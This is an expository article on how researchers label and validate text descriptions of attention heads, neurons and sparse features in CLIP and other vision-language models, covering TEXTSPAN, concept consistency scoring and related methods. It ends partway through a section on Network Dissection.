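# Validating text labels for the internal components of vision-language models

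## What a text label claims about a component

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images and text together, for instance to match a photograph with a caption or answer a question about it. Internally, they do arithmetic on long lists of numbers that come without descriptions. Interpretability researchers pick out a component (an internal part of the model that they can examine on its own) and give it a label (a word or short text that describes what the component responds to or does). People then use these labels, for example, to decide which components to switch off in a model that identifies birds by the scenery behind them.

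A text label can describe what a component responds to or what it does. A component can have one of these properties without the other, which causes much of the difficulty in checking labels.

Researchers had already labelled single units in image classifiers, as in Network Dissection (2017). For vision-language models, the practice starts with *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which described units inside CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. Some of these neurons responded to one subject in several forms. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, the "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Neuroscientists had reported human brain cells with a similar range in 2005, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

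Goh and colleagues chose their labels by hand, after looking at hundreds of images that activated each neuron. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from one layer to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to two or more unrelated things, and the team could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%. One polysemantic neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The team also found "region neurons", which responded to the place names, architecture, clothing and faces of some part of the world, and conservatively estimated that these made up about 4% of the total.

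### CLIP and the vision transformer

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and both vectors lie in the same space. The similarity of an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

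CLIP is trained on batches of images with their captions. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. CLIP can then classify images into categories it was not specifically trained to recognize, which is called "zero-shot classification". To do this, one puts each class name into a template ("An image of a Chihuahua"), encodes the resulting texts, and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. Every sentence defines a direction in the same space as the image vectors, so one can compare a vector from inside the image encoder with a sentence. CLIP is an old model by now, but larger vision-language systems widely use it as their image encoder (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025, *From What to How*).

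Goh and colleagues worked on a convolutional version of CLIP, but much of the later work concerns versions that use a vision transformer as the image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state becomes the representation of the whole image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to a running total called the residual stream.

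A layer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads work side by side. For the class token, each head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, takes the weighted sum of the transformed tokens, and adds the result to the stream. This is how information from the patches gets into the class token. The second part, the MLP, processes each token separately through a row of intermediate units. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a transformer as one of these units. Its activation is a single number.

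Since every layer only adds, the final image representation is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it out as follows, leaving aside a normalisation step that they treat separately:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $Z^0$ is the starting state of the tokens, $\text{MSA}^l$ and $\text{MLP}^l$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $l$, "cls" selects the class token, and the matrix $P$ maps everything into the shared space. The attention term splits into one vector per head, $c(I)$. This vector is the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds straight to the final representation. The head's influence on later layers is its indirect effect, which has no separate term in the sum above.

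Researchers usually measure how much a component matters by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over a dataset and seeing what changes. The two replacements can give different results. If a head adds the same vector to every image's representation, replacing its output with zero removes that vector, while replacing it with the average changes nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders

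Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe with a single label. The common explanation for them, which Feldhus and Kopf summarise, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model to rewrite each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions. In the notation of Dreyer and colleagues:

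$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{SAE}}}a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\varepsilon(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, or sparse feature, and $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation on the input $\mathbf{x}$. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The error term $\varepsilon(\mathbf{x})$ is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so nothing in it gets a feature or a label. Dreyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 30,000 features on CLIP's class token, with at most 64 features active on any one image.

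An encoder computes the activations, $a(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and a separate decoder provides the directions $\mathbf{v}_i$. The encoder weights therefore determine when a feature is active, while the decoder weights determine what it adds when active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output.

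Generative vision-language models, which write captions or answer questions, typically run the image through an encoder such as CLIP's. A small trained network then converts the resulting patch vectors into tokens of the size the language model takes. The language model processes these image tokens in one sequence with the words of the prompt and generates its answer, so components worth labelling can be in the language model too. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons there that respond to particular image content, and altering them can remove concepts from captions.

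### One label, three claims

Gandelsman and colleagues labeled head 11 in layer 21 of a mid-sized CLIP model "Geo-locations". They arrived at the label using TEXTSPAN, an algorithm that selects from a fixed list the texts that best account for how the head's output varies between images. The top five texts include "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and "Photo captured in the Arizona desert". A reader could interpret the label in three ways.

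The input claim is that the component is active when X is in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines such a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, $x\rightarrow f_k(x)$. The label therefore has to be right about when the component is inactive as well as when it is active. "Arizona" would be a bad label for a neuron that fires for every outdoor photograph, even though that neuron fires for every photograph of the Arizona desert. An attention head has no single activation value because its output is a vector (768 numbers in this model), and the paper leaves heads out of its framework, which covers only units with one activation value. To test a label for head 11, one has to choose a number first, such as the inner product of $c(I)$ with the vector for "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", and whether the label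 passes can depend on that choice.

The output claim is that the component pushes the representation towards X. The function to approximate maps the component's activation to the network's output, with the rest of the layer held fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues treat this as a different problem, which may need different methods. For head 11, the claim is that $c(I)$ points towards texts about places, so the image ends up closer to those texts than it would without the head.

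Last comes the use claim, that the model's answers depend on X through this component. It makes sense only relative to a task. When CLIP chooses between two class texts, the length of the image vector is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. With $\hat{t}$ and $\hat{s}$ for the two text vectors scaled to length one, the head's direct contribution to the choice is proportional to

$$\langle c(I),\;\hat{t}-\hat{s}\rangle$$

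A head's output vector affects the choice between two texts only through the difference in its inner products with them. A vector pointing towards Seoul can determine the choice between Seoul and Rio de Janeiro, but it has about the same inner product with the texts for a beagle and a basset hound, so removing the head doesn't change the answer there.

### How the claims come apart

In the beagle example, the use claim fails because the answer does not depend on the head, even though the head tracks where the photograph was taken and writes place into the representation. The use claim can also fail on a geographical task. If two heads supply the same information, removing one may change very little, and the same model has other heads with related labels. In one example from Gandelsman and colleagues, head 13 in layer 22 contributes towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" from the patches that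 show the Eiffel Tower.

For the input claim to hold while the output claim fails, the head's output would have to vary with location along directions unrelated to place names. The best measurements of such mismatches come from language models. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 sparse features of Gemma-2-2B for which they had well-supported descriptions of both what activates the feature and which words become more likely when it is amplified. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. One feature activates on currency terms, and an existing label based only on activations reads "Currency and exchange rates". Amplifying it promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", so a label based only on its output would have described it as a geography feature.

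Most of the 70.7% (63.7% of all the features) consists of pairs with a recognisable link, such as a tourism feature that promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", and a more lenient judge would count some of those as the same topic. For the remaining 7%, Liu and colleagues could establish no connection at all, as with the feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British usages such as "whilst". A language model also has to predict the next word, so one would expect it to have features that turn a topic into its likely continuation. CLIP's image encoder does not predict the next word, and its share of mismatches could well be lower, but this work includes no comparable count for CLIP.

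Even the phrase "pushes towards X" implies that the component pushes the same way on every input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed individual active features, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Features whose effect had a consistent direction were rare.

The opposite mismatch, where a component promotes a concept that isn't in the image, is easy to produce in CLIP. One CLIP neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. A head could likewise push towards "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" whenever a picture contains Korean lettering, even if it shows a restaurant in Berlin. Goh and colleagues found a milder mismatch in their East Africa neuron. It fires most strongly for flags,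 country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to be mostly about ethnicity. A label that accurately describes the strongest examples would therefore be misleading about how the neuron usually behaves.

The use claim can hold when the other two largely fail. Answers can depend on location through the head only if its output has some relation to location, but the head need not be selective for it. Suppose the head responds mainly to vegetation, which differs between countries, and writes nothing that resembles a place name, but a later layer uses its output to tell Norway from Portugal. "Active when a location is recognisable" would then describe the input poorly, and the head's direct effect would not push the output towards places, but removing the head would still make the model's answers about countries worse.

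A model can also have an ability that doesn't correspond to any single component. CLIP often recognises that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even identifies the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and found none. They suspected that the information is encoded as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated structure. Good performance on a geography test is therefore weak evidence that any particular head should be labelled "geolocation".

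### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input: active when X is in the image | Activations recorded on a probe dataset (a fixed set of test images); new or edited images with and without X | Whether the activity changes anything further on |
| Output: pushes towards X | Comparing the component's direct effect with text vectors; steering, which forces the activation to a chosen value | Which images trigger the component in normal operation |
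| Use: answers depend on X through it | Ablation on a task, set against the ablation of randomly chosen components; attribution scores, which estimate a component's share in one prediction | Which property of the image the component carried |

The last cell matters for head 11. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated their location heads on a bird-classification task where the background misleads the model, and accuracy rose on the worst-affected group of images. This is evidence that the model uses those heads, but it fits the labels "geolocation" and "water in the background" equally well.

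The way a label is produced also determines which claim it initially supports. Goh and colleagues picked neuron labels by hand, and Dreyer and colleagues labelled sparse features, in both cases using the images that most activate the component. Their labels therefore begin as input claims. A TEXTSPAN label begins as an output claim because it describes a head's direct effect. Neither procedure tests whether the model uses the component in the way the label suggests.

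Researchers check labels mostly against what activates a component, at least for language models. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists ten studies that score a description by how well another model can predict activations from it, and three that intervene on the component and look at the output. Oikarinen and colleagues say that covering only the input side is perhaps the most significant limitation of their own framework. They think an ideal explanation describes both the input and output functions, possibly with a different text for each.

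## Labelling attention heads by text-span decomposition

TEXTSPAN first picked sentences that fit the output of head 11, and people then summed up those sentences with the label "Geo-locations". Either step can go wrong, and the usual check on the second step doesn't catch errors in the first.

### From layers to heads

The formula for CLIP's image representation has one term per attention layer. To get from layers to heads, Gandelsman and colleagues write out what an attention layer adds to the class token. The weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ is $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, and the fixed matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ transforms the token's vector $z_i^{l-1}$:

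$$[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

The matrix $P$ is linear, so one can apply it to each term separately. This gives a vector for every combination of head and token, and summing over tokens gives the head's direct effect:

$$c^{l,h}(I)=\sum_i P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Summing over heads instead gives each image patch's contribution, which the same paper uses to draw heatmaps of the regions that increase an image's similarity to a text.

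The one complication is the normalisation step before $P$, which subtracts a mean from the class token's final vector, divides by a standard deviation and applies learned constants. Both statistics are known once the model has processed the image, so Gandelsman and colleagues fold the division into $P$ and share the leftover term equally among the contributions. The contributions still add up to the true representation, but the equal split is a convention, and other splits would give the same total.

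They labelled heads in ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each and was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. To see which layers matter, they replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all but the last four attention layers also reduced accuracy only slightly, so they labelled the 64 heads in those four layers. This method can't show what an early head does if it works mainly through later heads, because such a head would have almost no direct effect.

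### The algorithm, line by line

TEXTSPAN takes two matrices and a number. Each row of $C$ holds the head's output for one of $K$ images. Each row of $R$ holds CLIP's vector for one of $M$ candidate texts, after projection onto the span of the head's outputs, so that only the part of the text's vector that the head could produce remains. The number $m$ is how many texts to return. The algorithm then runs as follows:

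1. Compute $D=RC^{T}$, which contains the inner product of every text with the head's output on every image.
2. For each text, calculate the variance of these inner products across the images.
3. Select the text $j^*$ with the largest variance and add it to the list.
4. Write $r$ for the selected text's vector and remove from every head output $c_k$ the part that lies along it, so that $c_k$ becomes $c_k-\left(c_k\cdot r\,/\,r\cdot r\right)r$.
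5. Subtract the same kind of projection from every candidate text's vector.
6. Return to the first step until the list contains $m$ texts.

The aim is to find the set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ that explains as much as possible of the variance in the head's output:

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\right\|^2$$

If any direction were allowed, principal component analysis could find the exact set of directions that explains the most variance in a head's outputs. TEXTSPAN must choose its directions from a fixed list of texts, where no such exact solution exists, so it picks the best available text in each round and never reconsiders it.

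The method selects texts by how much of the variance in a head's output they explain, so it ignores anything the head adds equally to every image. It also ignores sign, so a text can come first because the head pushes some images strongly away from it. A label such as "Photo taken in Paris, France" names only one end of a direction and leaves the opposite end unlabelled.

The fifth step removes what the remaining texts share with those already chosen, which changes what the later texts mean as labels. For head 9 in layer 21, the list begins with a blue colour palette and continues with purple, pink and orange. Before TEXTSPAN selects the purple sentence, it removes everything that sentence's vector shares with the blue one. It then selects the purple sentence for the part that remains, although the list shows the whole sentence.

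The selection rule also differs slightly from the target formula. The variance of an inner product grows with the squared length of the text's remaining vector, and the published pseudocode doesn't rescale these vectors to equal length. The rule can therefore select a text with a long remaining vector over a better-aligned text with a short one.

The algorithm processes the texts only as vectors, so they don't have to make sense. The top text for head 3 in layer 20 is "Intrica wood carvingte", apparently a garbled phrase about intricate wood carving.

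### The candidate pool

To build the pool of 3,498 candidate sentences, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general image descriptions that each present one characteristic. After looking at the first results, they manually prompted ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. The pool therefore has the most sentences for patterns they had already noticed, and a head that responds somewhat to letters has many sentences about letters to match.

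TEXTSPAN returns $m$ texts for every head, even if the right description isn't in the pool. A small invented example shows how this can produce wrong labels.

Suppose that a head's output varies almost entirely along one direction $u$ (a vector of length one), which tracks how prominent palm trees are in the picture. The pool has no sentence about palm trees. It does have "Photo taken in Bora Bora, French Polynesia", whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with $u$, "A meadow" with a cosine of 0.3, and "An image with dogs" with a cosine of 0.1. All the text vectors have length one and lie within the space of the head's outputs. If the output on image $k$ is $a_k u$, and $a_k$ has variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance for a text $t$ is

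$$\text{Var}\left(\langle a_k u,\,t\rangle\right)=\langle u,t\rangle^2\,\sigma^2$$

This comes to $0.64\sigma^2$ for Bora Bora, $0.09\sigma^2$ for the meadow and $0.01\sigma^2$ for the dogs. TEXTSPAN selects the Bora Bora description, which alone accounts for 64% of the head's variance. But the head would respond in the same way to palm trees in a Los Angeles car park, so this high share does not show that it detects location.

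The initial projection can further increase the share of variance a sentence removes without making the sentence more accurate. If the part of the Bora Bora vector unrelated to palm trees lies outside the space of the head's outputs, the projection deletes that part. The remaining vector points exactly along $u$, so the subtraction in the fourth step removes all of the variance instead of 64%.

Looking at example images may not reveal the mistake. Gandelsman and colleagues checked their labels by retrieving the ImageNet images whose head output has the largest inner product with the top text, and found the images matched the text in most cases. For the palm-tree head, this would retrieve the images with the most prominent palm trees, and many of them would show tropical beaches, which fit the sentence about Bora Bora well enough.

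Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, describe the same problem for methods that take the most similar texts. A direction that represents a red apple may get the label "apple" or "red" if the pool has only those two. They also object that TEXTSPAN depends on the images used to record the outputs, and that one list per head is too coarse. Their method, SITH, uses no images. It decomposes a head's matrix $W_{VO}$ into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from the tokens and one that it writes, and each pair has a strength. It then describes a direction as a positively weighted sum of a few texts, so "red" and "apple" can appear together. The positive weights also fix the sign problem.

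For head 7 in layer 22 of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the texts for the strongest direction in the weights include "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TEXTSPAN's first four texts for that head name the four seasons. This agreement is encouraging because TEXTSPAN used the head's recorded outputs, while the other method used only its weights. But the weights only show what a head can output, and its output on a given image also depends on where it attends and what the image contains there.

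SITH still needs a pool of candidate texts. It scores each text on how well it fits the unexplained part of the direction and adds a bonus for resembling the texts already chosen. Gentile and colleagues added the bonus because unrelated texts are hard to interpret. The bonus makes the lists easier to read, but it also makes agreement among the texts on a list weaker evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

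### What the reconstruction test shows

The main quantitative evidence for TEXTSPAN is a reconstruction test. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 and replaced each head's output with its projection onto that head's selected texts. They replaced the other terms in the sum (the MLPs and the earlier attention layers) with averages. With 60 texts per head, the model reached 72.77% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The averaging probably accounts for some of the 2.5-point drop, because averaging the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

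They also ran the test with two other pools of the same size, one made of the 3,498 most common English words and the other of random vectors with no text attached. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both alternatives at every list length plotted, from 10 to 60 entries. So descriptions of images fit the outputs of CLIP's heads better than arbitrary directions do.

The reconstruction's accuracy is much weaker evidence that any particular text names what a head does, because the reconstruction depends only on the space that the texts span together. Replacing the 60 texts with 60 others that span the same space would give exactly the same accuracy with a completely different list of texts.

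A head's output is also easier to reconstruct from 60 texts than one would expect from its 768 coordinates. Gentile and colleagues give the rank of each head's matrix in this architecture as 64, which means the head can only write into a 64-dimensional part of the space (the normalisation constants add a little to this). TEXTSPAN projects the texts into that part before it starts, so almost any 60 texts would cover 60 of roughly 64 dimensions. Even a badly chosen pool should therefore reconstruct the output fairly well with that many texts.

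Another experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues fits this explanation. They generated a larger pool of 28,767 sentences by asking ChatGPT for characteristics of each ImageNet class. This pool gave higher accuracy than the general one when the lists were short, but about the same accuracy with 60 texts per head. The choice of pool matters most for the first few texts. The one-word labels are based on roughly the first five, but the shortest list in the reconstruction test had ten.

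### Heads without a clear role

Many lists don't suggest any single property. For example, the top five texts for head 4 in layer 21 mention dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack a description of the property the head captures, or the head may have a coherent role only in combination with other heads.

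TEXTSPAN's output looks the same in all three cases. A larger pool would help if a description is missing, and running the algorithm on the summed output of several heads could reveal a shared role, but a researcher can't tell from an incoherent list which of these to try. A missing description can also have a worse result, as in the palm-tree example, where it leads to a coherent list with the wrong meaning.

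### From five sentences to one word

For their own applications, Gandelsman and colleagues read the texts and annotated each head's role by hand. Madasu, Lal and colleagues automated this step in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024). They labelled five heads themselves, gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and had it label the remaining heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. They then checked by hand how often the texts matched the label.

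In a follow-up, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the hand check with the Concept Consistency Score (CCS). For a head $h$ with top five texts $T_1,\dots,T_5$ and label $C_h$, the score is the number of texts that fit the label:

$$\text{CCS}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}\left[T_i\text{ aligns with }C_h\right]$$

Three language models serve as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. A text counts toward a head's score only if all three independently rate it as consistent with the head's label. Heads that score 5 are "high", those that score 3 are "moderate", and those that score 0 or 1 are "low". Heads that score 2 or 4 are not grouped. The follow-up uses the groups to choose which heads to switch off in tests of accuracy and social bias.

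To check the judges' reliability, one of the paper's authors rated 100 texts from three of the models against their labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.83. This is good agreement, but it comes from a single rater with a stake in the result, and it concerns only whether a sentence fits a word.

Across the six models, 16.7% to 32.8% of heads score 5. The table also gives the share of heads that score 3 or more, summed from the published distribution, because the 2024 hand check used the same threshold of three matching texts.

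| Model and training data | CCS of 5 (2025) | CCS of 3 or more (2025) | At least 3 texts match, checked by hand (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 16.7% | 75.0% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 22.9% | 62.6% | 14.5% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 20.8% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 27.1% | 77.1% | 16.6% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 25.0% | 65.7% | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 32.8% | 84.4% | 56.2% |

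The language-model judges passed far more heads than the human check did for every model, even though a text needed all three votes. For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the share was more than four times as high. The judges aren't necessarily the cause, because ChatGPT may have written different labels the second time. Either way, the result depends heavily on how one runs the procedure. The ranking of models also changes, since OpenAI's ViT-B/16 did twice as well as the LAION-2B version in the human check, but the LAION-2B version has more heads with a perfect CCS. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B comes first on all three measures.

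### What the score measures

CCS is calculated from a label and five sentences, without any images or activations. Images matter only earlier, when TEXTSPAN selects the sentences. The score therefore measures whether the five sentences agree with the label that a language model chose to summarise them.

The palm-tree head could get the full score of 5. If the pool contained sentences about Bora Bora, Samoa, the Seychelles and other tropical places, these might well be the head's top five texts. ChatGPT would then label the head "Locations", and the judges would approve all five sentences.

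The score also depends on how broad the label is. Of the 21 heads in the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 with a CCS of 5, three have the label "Descriptive" or "Descriptions" and one has the label "Visual". Almost any sentence about a picture fits those words. Madasu and colleagues label one of these heads, head 9 in layer 23, "Descriptive". The texts Gandelsman and colleagues list for it describe an ornate cathedral, a close-up of a reptile, a seagull, a clover and futuristic space exploration.

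Head 1 in the same layer has a similar mixture of texts, with a retro diner, an intense athlete, a futuristic bioreactor, retro gaming and an antique artefact. Its label is "Diverse", and it scores 0 or 1, presumably because no single sentence is diverse. If both papers used the same texts (they did for head 5 of that layer, and almost did for head 6 of layer 21), the difference between a perfect score and one of the lowest results from which vague adjective ChatGPT picked.

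Even a sensible label needn't be specific to one head. In the same model, at least ten heads with a score of 3 or 5 have the label "Locations". Madasu and colleagues (2024) measure this overlap with an "entanglement score" based on how often heads share a label. The score is lower for the two large models (0.34 and 0.36) than for the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54). Heads labelled "Locations" may still respond to different aspects of a place, which the shared label doesn't distinguish.

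### Do two sets of labels agree?

Both groups labelled heads in the LAION-2B ViT-L/14, so readers can compare their labels head by head, although neither paper does. Gandelsman and colleagues present nine heads with one-word labels. Madasu and colleagues published labels for heads that scored 5, 3, 1 or 0, but not 2 or 4.

| Layer and head | Label from Gandelsman and colleagues | Label from Madasu and colleagues | CCS |
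|---|---|---|---|
| 21, head 11 | Geo-locations | Locations | 5 |
| 22, head 1 | Shapes | Shapes | 5 |
| 22, head 3 | Objects | Objects | 5 |
| 22, head 6 | Animals | Animals | 5 |
| 22, head 8 | Letters | Letters | 5 |
| 22, head 2 | Locations | not listed | 2 or 4 |
| 22, head 11 | Colors | not listed | 2 or 4 |
| 23, head 10 | Counting | not listed | 2 or 4 |
| 23, head 12 | Textures | not listed | 2 or 4 |

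Five of the nine heads have labels in both papers, and all five pairs agree if "Geo-locations" and "Locations" count as the same. Two near matches are outside the table. Gandelsman and colleagues call head 13 in layer 22 a geolocation head, and the CCS paper labels it "Locations". The "Textures" row may contain an error, because Gandelsman and colleagues' appendix lists the same five texture sentences for head 0 in layer 22, which the CCS paper labels "Patterns" with a score of 5.

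This agreement is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. The nine heads were picked as examples, probably because their texts were easy to sum up, and the five that allow a comparison all have perfect scores. Gandelsman is also a co-author of the 2024 paper whose labelling procedure the CCS paper reuses, and if any of these heads were among the five hand-labelled examples that ChatGPT saw, some of the agreement was built in. Most importantly, both groups summarised sentences from the same algorithm applied to the same model. A person and a language model can be expected to agree that five sentences about letters are about letters, even if TEXTSPAN picked the wrong sentences for that head.

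### Vision transformers other than CLIP

TEXTSPAN relies on CLIP's shared space for images and text, which most vision models lack. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to five such models: DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. Their software traces a model's computation backwards from the final representation and splits it into contributions, stopping wherever it meets a nonlinear operation. For each component $i$ they then train a linear map $f_i$ that carries its contribution $c_i$ into CLIP's space, by minimising

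$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\left\|f_i^{T}f_i-I\right\|$$

averaged over images. The first part makes the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's own representation $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component which mostly encodes shape still mostly encodes shape after the mapping.

Labels can be tested on DeiT in a way they can't on CLIP, because DeiT is a classifier trained on ImageNet and has a vector for each of the 1,000 classes in its own space. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TEXTSPAN on these class vectors to get ten reference classes for each component. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TEXTSPAN with CLIP's vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches. On average, 18.5% of the ten classes matched, compared with 15.5% without the rotation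 constraint and 8% with a single map for all components. Picking ten classes at random would give about 1%.

The method finds a real signal, but more than eight out of ten texts differ from the reference. Exact matching is a strict standard, since it treats "bookcase" and "library" as a mismatch even though they are close in meaning. For one component, the reference list consists mainly of furniture and interiors, such as "wardrobe" and "dining table". The mapped list shares three of those classes and adds a filing cabinet and a bookstore, but it also includes a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a mushroom. Someone who saw only the mapped list would have trouble guessing that the component is about rooms.

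Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that components often don't correspond one-to-one with features such as colour or shape. In the ImageNet-trained models, many components encode the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, single components don't respond strongly to any feature, but combinations of them encode features well. Gandelsman and colleagues had suggested this kind of joint encoding as a reason why some heads have no clear role.

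They therefore gave up on fixed labels and scored every pair of component and feature. They represented a feature such as "pattern" as the space spanned by a few texts, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern". The score is the correlation across images, within that space, between the component's contribution and the whole representation. This avoids forcing one word onto each component, but the score still depends on the texts that define the feature, which they say they chose arbitrarily.

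### Heads in models that generate text

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to models that write text, including vision-language models such as LLaVA-NeXT. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on that work, relates the technique to TEXTSPAN. *Head Pursuit* uses the model's unembedding matrix instead of a pool of sentences. This matrix turns the final internal vector into a score for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, and each of its rows is the direction for one token.

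In each round, the algorithm selects the token whose direction has the largest total inner product with a head's outputs, ignoring signs. It then refits the weights of all the tokens selected so far and repeats on what remains unexplained. For one head in the language model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens are December, July, April, October and February. For another, which Basile and colleagues call "Politics", they are COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton. The vocabulary comes with the model, so no one had to write a pool of candidate descriptions, but it has no entry for a property that takes a phrase to describe.

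Most of the paper works in the opposite direction, from a concept to the heads. Basile and colleagues start with a list of words, such as colours, restrict the matrix to those tokens, and rank heads by how much of their variance the restricted set explains. For image classification with LLaVA-NeXT, they built the lists from class names. Two datasets of handwritten and photographed digits led to largely overlapping sets of heads, as did two datasets of satellite and aerial images, which is some evidence that the ranking follows meaning. They also reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs to see whether the model's answers changed, using randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a comparison.

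Starting from a concept means that nobody has to name a head, but the method still depends on a list of texts. Basile and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy word lists can bias the selection towards spurious concepts. The ranking would also still return sixteen "best" colour heads if no head in the model specialised in colours.

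## Labelling neurons and sparse features by concept matching and captioning

TEXTSPAN labels a head from its output vectors. Neurons and sparse features have a single activation value, so researchers can rank the images in a probe dataset by how strongly they activate the component. Most labelling methods start from that ranking. Concept matching compares it with a fixed list of words, and captioning has a model describe the top images. A sparse feature also has a fixed direction, which researchers can compare with text vectors without using any images.

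### Concept matching

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of neurons in image classifiers. In the convolutional networks they studied, a neuron applies the same operation at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of one number. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several image collections with concept labels, most of them for individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure scores how well a neuron $k$ outlines each of 1,197 concepts:

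1. Record the neuron's activation map on every image.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$.
4. For each concept $c$, divide the overlap between this region and the labelled region $L_c(x)$ by the area they cover together, with both summed over the dataset:

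$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Assign the concept with the highest score, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

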